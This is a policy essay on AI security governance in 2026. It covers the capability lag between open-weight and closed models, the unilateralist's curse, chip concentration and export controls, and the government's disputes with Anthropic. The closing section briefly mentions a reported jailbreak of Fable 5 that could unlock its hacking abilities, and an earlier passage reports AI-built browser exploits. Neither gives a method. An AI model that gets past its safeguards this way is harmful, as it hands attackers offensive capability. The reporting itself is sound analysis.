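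Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August. The research group Epoch AI combines many hacking tests into one index. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on this index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They put open-weight models six to seven months behind, a longer lag than AISI's figure, but they counted back from October. Counted from GLM-5.3's release, as AISI would do it, the lag is four or five months. Mantell and Stewart also caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

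Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi matched Mythos, a closed model from June, on three new and better-protected networks. It also reported that the gap between open-weight and closed models had "broadly held" since July.

| Open-weight model | Closest closed model | Lag at release | Measured by |
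|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026), short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026), network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026), combined index | between GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 4 to 5 months | calculated from scores in Mantell and Stewart |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026), network attacks | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | about 4 months | AISI |

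Outside hacking, how far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on the test. Epoch AI estimates that they have lagged by an average of four months in general capability since January 2026, while CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to a closed model from six months earlier. In at least one kind of coding, the gap has nearly closed. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7 percent for the model on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2.

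Open-weight models can become more dangerous even if their lag behind closed models stays the same, because both keep improving. By December, GPT-6 Astra and its successor had solved AISI's hardest network in every completed run, with their hacking safeguards switched off for the test. If the lag stays at four to seven months, anyone will be able to download a model that good in the first half of 2027.

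Closed developers also influence the lag. When a company sells access to a closed model, customers can use the model's outputs to help train a copy, whether or not the company wants them to. This technique, called distillation, costs less than training a model from scratch.

### Why one developer can decide for everyone

Suppose ten developers each have a model that could help people build weapons, and each is 5 percent likely to publish it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

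1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

or about 40 percent. With twenty developers it would be 64 percent. Nine of the ten could judge the risk correctly and still get the outcome they wanted to avoid.

Bostrom and two other philosophers, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. In one of their examples, a group of scientists has accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or careless, because everyone estimates the value of publishing with some error and the person with the most optimistic estimate acts. In a larger group, the most optimistic estimate is likely to be higher.

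The 40 percent figure assumes that developers decide independently, but real developers read the same research and watch the same rivals. Suppose that nine times out of ten the danger looks so obvious that nobody publishes, and the tenth time each developer has a 50 percent chance of publishing. Each still has a 5 percent chance overall, but the chance of at least one release falls to about 10 percent. The drawback is that when the shared evidence is misleading, about five of the ten developers publish.

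Rivalry, by contrast, makes a release more likely. A developer who expects somebody else to publish anyway has little reason to hold back. If that expectation raises each developer's chance of publishing from 5 to 10 percent, the chance of at least one independent release rises to 65 percent.

Bostrom et al.'s "The Unilateralist's Curse" suggests that people who can each act alone should talk to one another, or defer to the group, before doing so. It also notes that if every member has a veto, the most pessimistic one decides, and the group will pass up things worth doing. The curse is an argument against publishing model weights, but only when most well-informed developers would have said no.

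For ordinary releases, 5 percent is far too low, since Moonshot and Z.ai routinely publish the weights of their leading models. But when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, it held back the weights until August 28 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as the reason for a delay.

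Moonshot went further and removed hacking-related material from K3.1 Pro's training. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the model scored 81.0 percent on the company's own hacking test, against 90.5 percent for a similar version trained without the restrictions. The restricted model still beat its predecessor. Moonshot said its aim was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability." This rule does limit what Moonshot can release, but it allows the company to publish a model with stronger hacking ability whenever a closed developer builds one.

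### The July letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026, reports that American officials might ban US companies from using Chinese open-weight models started a public argument. More than 200 companies and organizations, including Meta, Google, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter against restrictions dated July 24. OpenAI joined a few days later, according to CEPA, a think tank. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on July 27.

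The signers and Amodei agree on more than the argument suggested. Both accept that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. Amodei adds that he has never wanted a ban, and he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thinks banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses.

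The signers and Amodei disagree about who gains from broad access. The signers expect attackers to have advanced AI whatever happens, so they think defenders need models of comparable strength. They also think more people studying a model will find more of its faults, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defense takes years to deploy even in the best case.

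Both could be right about different fields. The signers draw much of their confidence from open-source software, where anyone can find a flaw and everyone can install the fix. That process works less well for dangerous capabilities, because when a developer publishes a safer version of a model, defenders may switch to it but an attacker can keep the old one.

Computer security ought to be the signers' best case, but the evidence is mixed. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive thinks the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a hospital can't change its tactics as fast as a criminal gang, which can do so in a week.

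An experiment at Epoch AI supports the critic. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The model worked from fixes that Firefox's developers had written but that hadn't yet reached users. The defenders had found the flaws first but were still exposed because delivering a fix takes time. The experiment shows that equal access to a model doesn't guarantee equal speed, but it was a controlled test of one program, so it doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders win overall.

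Anthropic used the lag by giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders first. Fasano and colleagues say these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software in the roughly five months before similar models became available to attackers. Whether five months is enough depends on how quickly people can repair the vulnerabilities. This approach also requires a company to decide which defenders to trust, which is centralized security on a small scale.

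The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. The signers want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms." Amodei wants mandatory tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and he would include China. Nobody can undo a release, so waiting for demonstrated harm means missing the best time to act. But the Wire China article warns that, without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, some judgments based on these tests will be wrong.

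Both sides have a financial stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models and loses customers to free alternatives. Many of the signers sell chips, cloud services or software that become more valuable when good models are free.

### What Washington and Beijing have done

The US government has mostly left open-weight models alone. In August 2026, the White House was finishing a voluntary system for checking the hacking abilities of advanced models. Citing three unnamed people familiar with the policy, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the system would not apply to open-weight models. The White House had not yet published the system, so the exemption rests on these sources' accounts.

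If they are right, the government would ask to examine a closed model before release but not an open-weight model with the same abilities a few months later, even though only the closed model could be withdrawn if something went wrong. The exemption may also make publishing weights slightly more attractive to a developer who wants to avoid a review, though the effect is probably small while reviews are voluntary. The Biden administration took a different view of AI, but its export rule on model weights also left out open models, as Just Security notes.

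American controls on closed models may have helped open ones in another way. On June 12, the Commerce Department required a license for any foreigner to use Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched them off worldwide. Within days, Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 and was advertising access without borders. The Lawfare article on the episode says the timing was no coincidence. That may be true of the advertising, but Z.ai must have started training the model months before the order. The episode is better evidence that customers who have lost access once will value a model nobody can switch off.

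China has moved toward more control. In early July, its Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, possibly by barring public release. Nine days after Reuters revealed the talks, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source, but also called for laws and early-warning systems to keep AI secure. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, see these aims combining in a tiered system. Developers could release basic models freely, the state would review frontier models, and the most sensitive ones would stay in China.

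On October 16, two Chinese ministries published a draft list of technologies whose export they would ban or restrict. It adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the proposed bans include core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defense, core government work or critical infrastructure. The draft would also ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restrict exports of tools that find security flaws.

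AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft AI export controls would not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or an API (the connection that lets other software use a model on the developer's servers). They would cover deploying models abroad if those models contain restricted technology. So a Chinese company could keep selling access to a powerful model while the state decided whether the model's weights could leave the country. The draft excludes technology that is already public, which is sensible because China couldn't retrieve it. Exporters of open-source technology would get simpler licensing, and the ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

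The controls were still a draft when the public comment period ended on November 15, although exporters had to start registering some transfers in October. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November. A final version could be stricter or looser. If it requires permission for frontier releases, one government would make the decisions that several developers now make separately, which would weaken the unilateralist's curse, at least within China. Because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, that government's decisions could also lengthen the frontier lag for everyone else.

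### Was openness chosen for security?

On the evidence so far, developers' releases of model weights mostly don't reflect a commitment to pluralistic security, although security arguments have accompanied them. Meta, for example, has changed course. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models were safer, and also that publishing them cost Meta little because it didn't make its money by selling access. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. In July 2026 Meta signed the letter in favor of open weights, which doesn't oblige it to publish anything. A company that had adopted pluralistic security as a principle would probably have been more consistent, though it might also have changed its mind as the models grew more dangerous.

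The letter compares concentrated and distributed control and gives reasons for preferring distributed control. But most of it is about competition, lower prices and American leadership, and its signers can decide only for themselves.

China comes closer to having a deliberate policy. Cheung and Wang describe its support for open weights as a considered response to a shortage of computing power. Published models give Chinese chipmakers something to design for, and the United States has no legal tools for regulating weights once they are public. Beijing regards open weights as a matter of China's own security and development. Its ministries are asking which technologies should leave the country, not whether the world is safer when millions of people hold strong models or when a few do.

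## Does concentrated computing power point to centralization?

China supports open weights partly because it is short of computing power, while most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. Published weights make capabilities available to anyone. Concentrated compute limits this spread because the owners of the chips can decide who trains the strongest models and who runs them in large numbers. But these owners compete with one another. They would have to act together, or obey someone who could command them all, for their chips to produce centralized security.

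### Why chips are easier to control than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) makes the standard argument for governing AI through its hardware. It points out that large AI projects are easy to detect because they need thousands of specialized chips in a data center that draws a great deal of power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the biggest systems have more than 100,000 chips and use as much power as a medium-sized city. The owner of a chip can keep other people from using it, which is much harder to do with data, algorithms or a trained model. Chips are also easy to count, and a few companies dominate key steps in making them, including design, fabrication and building the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

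A government that takes advantage of concentrated computing power can see who is building advanced AI and influence which systems get built, when and by whom. Buterin's emergency plan, in which industrial-scale AI hardware stops working without weekly signatures, would fail if anyone could make that hardware.

### Who has the chips

Nearly all the public figures on computing power come from Epoch AI, which infers them from customs records, company disclosures and satellite images, so they share any errors in its methods. Epoch counts compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the on-paper performance of one Nvidia H100, a chip that started shipping in 2022.

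About 72 percent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI also estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter.

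The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the two used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. Much of the rest probably went to recommendation systems, smaller developers and open-weight models.

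In November 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compared one of China's largest AI sites with the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to count the cooling units at Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, worked out how much computing equipment that cooling could support, and used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. Even at the top of the interval, Horinger would have an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power.

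The table uses figures from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, with simple division for the two rows on efficiency.

| | Colossus 2 | Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (H100-equivalents) | 1,112,000 | 81,000 |
| Power for computing equipment | 946 megawatts | 170 megawatts |
| Capital cost | $35.8 billion | $6.4 billion |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | about 1,180 | about 480 |
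| Cost per H100-equivalent | about $32,000 | about $79,000 |
| Projected compute | 1,824,000 in early 2027 | 141,000 in early 2028 |

If both projections are right, Horinger will have only about 8 percent as much compute as Colossus 2, even with an extra year.

Colossus 2 also shows how complicated control of compute can be. SpaceXAI owns the chips but shares them with Anthropic, a direct competitor. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for part of this site and all of the older Colossus 1 site nearby. SpaceXAI could hurt Anthropic by ending the arrangement, but it would lose a very large customer.

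### The investment loop

AI developers get increasing returns from data centers. They use them to train better models and serve more customers, then spend the added revenue on more data centers.

Anthropic is the most extreme example so far. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and in April it signed large expansions with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave as a supplier. In the third quarter it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

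In a naive illustration from Epoch AI, the top two developers start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, reaching 40 percent in about two and a half years and about 80 percent in five. This can't continue for long, because two companies that already use most of the world's chips can grow only as fast as chip production. For their compute to keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

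The loop also doesn't always favor whoever is ahead. Anthropic had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025, but its spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Epoch AI reports that the record size for a data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have each owned the largest site at some point. So far the loop has widened the gap between a small group and everyone else without producing a winner within the group. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, which leaves them far less to spend on chips.

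### What contracts, power and sites fix in place

Anthropic's recent deals show how far ahead a leading developer commits to computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, the expansions it signed with Amazon and Google in April total several gigawatts and will arrive over several years, while the computing equipment at Colossus 2 uses a little under one gigawatt. The Colossus deal alone could cost more in a year than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025. Such commitments make sense only for a company that expects to grow much larger.

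Suppliers respond to commitments on this scale by ordering chips, arranging electricity and constructing buildings, and then need the customer to keep growing. These investments are the large set-up costs that Pierson lists as a source of increasing returns. But Anthropic buys from several competing suppliers, so its commitments favor very large data centers more than they favor any single owner.

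A shortage of chips helps whoever ordered early. The think tank CNAS (2026) found that chip production had become the main limit on new computing capacity. New factories take years to build, so even a well-funded latecomer may have to wait. The shortage also makes each expansion more expensive, as with Arthur's hydroelectric dams, and the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 percent in early 2026.

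Electricity is another limit. The biggest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on AI data centers in 2026, about 2 percent of the country's output, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026), which calls the American lead fragile because of grid capacity, permits and political opposition. China has weaker chips but is hugely expanding its power supply (Yew and Wen, 2026). Horinger needs about two and a half times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same compute, and cheap electricity can partly make up for that disadvantage.

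Data centers fix where compute is located for decades, but they can be built quickly. SpaceXAI began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025. It had 278,000 H100-equivalents running there by October and four times as many by the following June, partly because it installed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. A rich company that can find chips and power can therefore join the leaders in less than a year and a half, so existing sites don't determine who will be ahead.

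Computing has been this concentrated before. *All Watched Over* describes how computers in the 1960s were large machines from companies such as IBM, before the work of hobbyists led to the Apple II and the personal computer. The leading AI models need more and more computing power, but the amount needed for any particular capability keeps falling.

### How fast can a follower catch up?

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of k each year, and a follower has 1/m of the leader's compute. After t years the capability needs only 1/k^t of the original compute, so the follower reaches it when k^t = m, or

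t = ln(m) / ln(k)

With k = 3, the follower needs 2.1 years if it has a tenth of the leader's compute and 4.2 years if it has a hundredth. Multiplying the leader's advantage by ten adds only about two years, so even a very uneven distribution of chips gives an authority limited time.

In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), the writer Dan Wang says that the United States has roughly seven times China's compute and that its leading developers are six to nine months ahead. With m = 7 and k = 3, the formula gives a lag of 1.8 years. For a lag of six to nine months, k would have to be between 13 and 49.

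It would be a mistake to read this as the speed at which algorithms improve. The simple formula leaves out the growth of the follower's own compute. If that compute grows by a factor of g each year, the lag becomes

t = ln(m) / ln(k × g)

The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If China's compute grows at the same rate, k = 3 gives a lag of just under a year. The observed lag then implies a k between 5 and 20, which is still high.

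Distillation probably explains part of the remainder. Amodei argues in his July statement for Anthropic that it lets Chinese developers build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow, and brings them within a few months of the American frontier. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim, but the mechanism is sound. Published research also helps, because followers can skip experiments that others have already run. Total compute is also a poor guide to training compute. American companies use much of theirs to serve customers, so the difference in compute between an American and a Chinese training run may be less than sevenfold.

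All these shortcuts work better for catching up than for overtaking, and none gives the follower more chips. A country with a seventh of the compute may match the leader's model within a year, but it can run only about a seventh as many copies. If pluralistic security depends on AI systems checking every hospital's software for flaws, the defenders need many copies as well as a good model.

### American export controls

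The United States tries to keep m large by requiring licenses for the export of advanced chips. In May 2026, the Commerce Department confirmed that the requirement covers any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company is located, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Officials disputed whether the rules had ever had a loophole.

Chinese customers could rent American chips more easily than they could buy them. Epoch AI noted in April that they could generally use the chips in foreign data centers without breaking the rules. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian article based on reporting by the South China Morning Post, puts this rented compute at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

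Three weeks after that forecast, on November 16, the Commerce Department issued a rule that restricts sales to third-party data centers in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licenses for five more countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The five are Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives November 19 as the effective date. It is too early to know whether the rule works, and Chinese customers may look for data centers in countries it doesn't list.

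*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. A scandal can be a good reason to tighten a rule, but a default develops this way, as officials fix immediate problems.

Smuggling shows the limits of controls on physical chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, roughly a third of the country's compute. Some of the evidence comes from mismatched trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

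The US government has also loosened its export controls. It now has a policy for licensing sales to China of the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip, if the exporter shows that the sale won't reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank that wants the controls kept, calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The government could reverse the policy later, but it would have little chance of recovering chips already sold.

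### Can Huawei close the gap?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output in H100-equivalents is 880,000 to Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4 percent. Huawei's output is also slightly less than the compute that Chinese customers were already renting abroad, which helps explain why the November rule matters.

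The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign memory, which Epoch expects to run out this year. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China makes in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

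These figures somewhat exaggerate Huawei's weakness in running existing models, where the speed of moving data often matters more than the speed of calculation. If the newest Huawei chip sells for about $20,000, as Epoch assumes, it moves as much data per dollar as a leading Nvidia chip. But Nvidia's software is more mature, so its customers can use more of the performance they pay for.

Huawei hopes to catch up by stacking layers of circuits, but the first AI chip built this way isn't due until 2030. Export controls are therefore likely to preserve a large American advantage in compute for the rest of the decade. They also give China a strong reason to build a supply chain that Washington can't control. If China eventually succeeds, chips will be a much weaker point of control than they are now.

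### Other countries' programs

Governments elsewhere worry about depending on either power. According to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), delegates from over 100 countries adopted a declaration in February 2026 in favor of AI sovereignty, defined as complete independence from foreign technology platforms. Few governments are close to that. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based partly on a June 2026 workshop, describes national compute clusters and other projects in the European Union, the Gulf and the Indo-Pacific, but finds that many lack clear funding and technical expertise.

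A national data center doesn't give a country much independence if the chips inside it are American. Honduras launched its "sovereign" AI platform with a Californian company working through the state telecom firm. The United States encourages such deals through an export program that offers federal support for packages of American AI technology. Huawei would be the obvious alternative, but it has put off selling its AI chips worldwide because it can't meet demand in China, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

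Some countries have bargaining power from resources such as cheap energy or scarce minerals. The Stanford memo warns that they may be able to use it only once before their customers find other suppliers. It also discusses a "third stack", a shared alternative built on open-source models and a mix of hardware. Middle powers would have to agree on standards and pool their purchasing to build it, and Washington could undermine this by offering each of them a separate deal.

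The memo found that fear of dependence motivates these programs much more than fear of catastrophe. After the American government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June, people abroad reacted mainly with alarm about an American "kill switch". New rules on chips for countries such as Brazil and Singapore could well add to that alarm. Jedlička expects resistance of this kind when power concentrates, though so far it has produced more declarations than computing capacity.

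Concentrated compute is also vulnerable to physical attack. Iranian strikes on the United Arab Emirates knocked out two of Amazon's three data centers in the region, which disrupted banking and payments. The country's rules on where data may be stored had limited the use of backups abroad. An authority that relied on a few large sites would have to defend them very well.

### When would concentration become central control?

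In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal describes a contest between two states in which private AI developers increasingly rival governments in power and reach. Power is concentrated in this contest, but the rivals have no common authority over them. A few rivals can check one another, as pluralistic security requires, but this is far from Buterin's world, in which nearly everyone has some means of defense.

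Security could become centralized if one rival outgrew all the others, and some people expect economies of scale to leave a single leading project. The compute figures don't show this happening yet. Centralization could also come about in two other ways that don't require one rival to win.

The five companies that hold 71 percent of computing power could agree on common limits and refuse to serve anyone who broke them. They would then be a close group enforcing rules on everyone else, which is centralized security even without a government. Agreement is easier among five companies than among many, but each could make money by serving customers the others had turned away, and competition law might forbid the agreement.

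A government could also become the gatekeeper. The United States has legal power over the companies and data centers on its territory, where most of the compute is, and its export rules cover American chips abroad. Those rules now mainly govern who gets the chips and where. To turn them into a security architecture, Washington would also have to control how people use the chips, for example by licensing large training runs or requiring hardware that stops working without permission. It would still need cooperation from Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, and from the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced lithography machines. Even then, it would not control the chips China makes itself.

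The November rule could make this step easier. To enforce it, officials have to find out who uses American chips in data centers around the world. Once they have the staff and records for that, asking what those customers are training would take much less work.

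## What do security arrangements between governments and AI developers fix in place?

Control over chips affects AI developers only indirectly. In 2026 the US government also dealt with developers directly, over how its own forces could use a model and when the public could get access to it. Officials made these decisions one at a time, often in a hurry, and the restrictions on public access ended within weeks. But some results of these episodes remain, such as secret tests and a court ruling, and they make the next intervention easier.

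### Anthropic's two limits

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, it also gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin described this history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

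Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition and couldn't directly see how the department used the model.

In fall 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argued that today's AI isn't reliable enough for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. He also worried that surveillance law hasn't caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing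 without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called the concerns understandable, but said the department had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He said that if Anthropic didn't accept by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to serve national defense, to get Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

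Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even outside their military work. Hegseth made the formal designation on March 3. On March 6, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

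Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, so the dispute went to two courts. In August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The department had backed away from its main argument, that Anthropic had a back door into models it had already delivered. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument, that it couldn't trust Anthropic, rested on the company's public criticism. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech.

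In September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under the other law. The technology industry association CCIA explains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the judges disagreed about intent. The law covers people who "manipulate" a system in order to "deny" its use. Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile states and saboteurs. The majority read both words neutrally, so a company can be a supply chain risk for openly enforcing limits in its contract. The dissenting judge thought the law required deception.

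The exclusion from the department's systems therefore still stood in December, but the wider ban was no longer in force. Neither result is final. The government was likely to appeal against Lin's ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling that left the exclusion in place, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

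### Eight replaceable suppliers

The department has changed how it buys AI, whatever the courts decide. OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems a day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In May the department announced agreements with eight companies to run their models on its classified networks. In June a presidential memorandum directed agencies to bring in models from several vendors, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system the military depends on.

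A government with eight suppliers can replace any one of them, so one company would struggle to insist on a limit that the others will waive. Competition among developers helped the government reject limits on its own conduct in this case, even though such competition might seem like a safeguard against central power. Buterin predicted that governments would exempt their militaries from safety rules. Here, the military avoided a company's own rules by dropping that company as a supplier.

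### Project Glasswing and the June order

In April, while the lawsuits were under way, Anthropic announced that its model Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at hacking and gave it only to selected defenders. No law or official required this program, called Project Glasswing.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on June 2, brought the government into this kind of arrangement. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models." Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners," whom they choose together with officials. The order cites the president's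 general authority and no particular statute. Its stated aim is to protect government and private computer systems without burdening innovation.

An earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days, and the cut to 30 helped win over skeptical companies. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that many people misunderstood the 30 days, which come before the release to trusted partners, not before the release to the public. Since the order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners' exclusive access can last, the government and a developer could in principle restrict a model to trusted partners indefinitely.

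Other parts of the order favor ordinary defenders. Officials are supposed to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. If this works, the government would be using its influence over a few developers to strengthen many separate defenders. This is one of the mixed forms proposed by people who dislike both purely centralized and purely pluralistic security.

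### Two models held back

Ten days after signing the order, the administration stopped relying on voluntary cooperation. On June 12 the Commerce Department issued a directive that led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, which had been released on June 9. By Anthropic's account, quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the directive covered every foreign national, including the company's own employees in the United States. An export order could cover those employees because American export law can treat access by a foreigner inside the country as an export.

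Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that might let anyone use Fable's hacking abilities. Amazon had apparently reported it. One official told Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security agencies strengthened their defenses, which might take a few weeks.

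Transformer argues that the government wanted to block Fable for everyone, including Americans, and used export controls because it knew Anthropic could comply only by shutting the model off. The official's remarks fit this reading. It is harder to know whether the motive was security or a grudge, given what had happened in February. Both models returned on July 1, about as soon as the official had predicted, which gives the security explanation some support.

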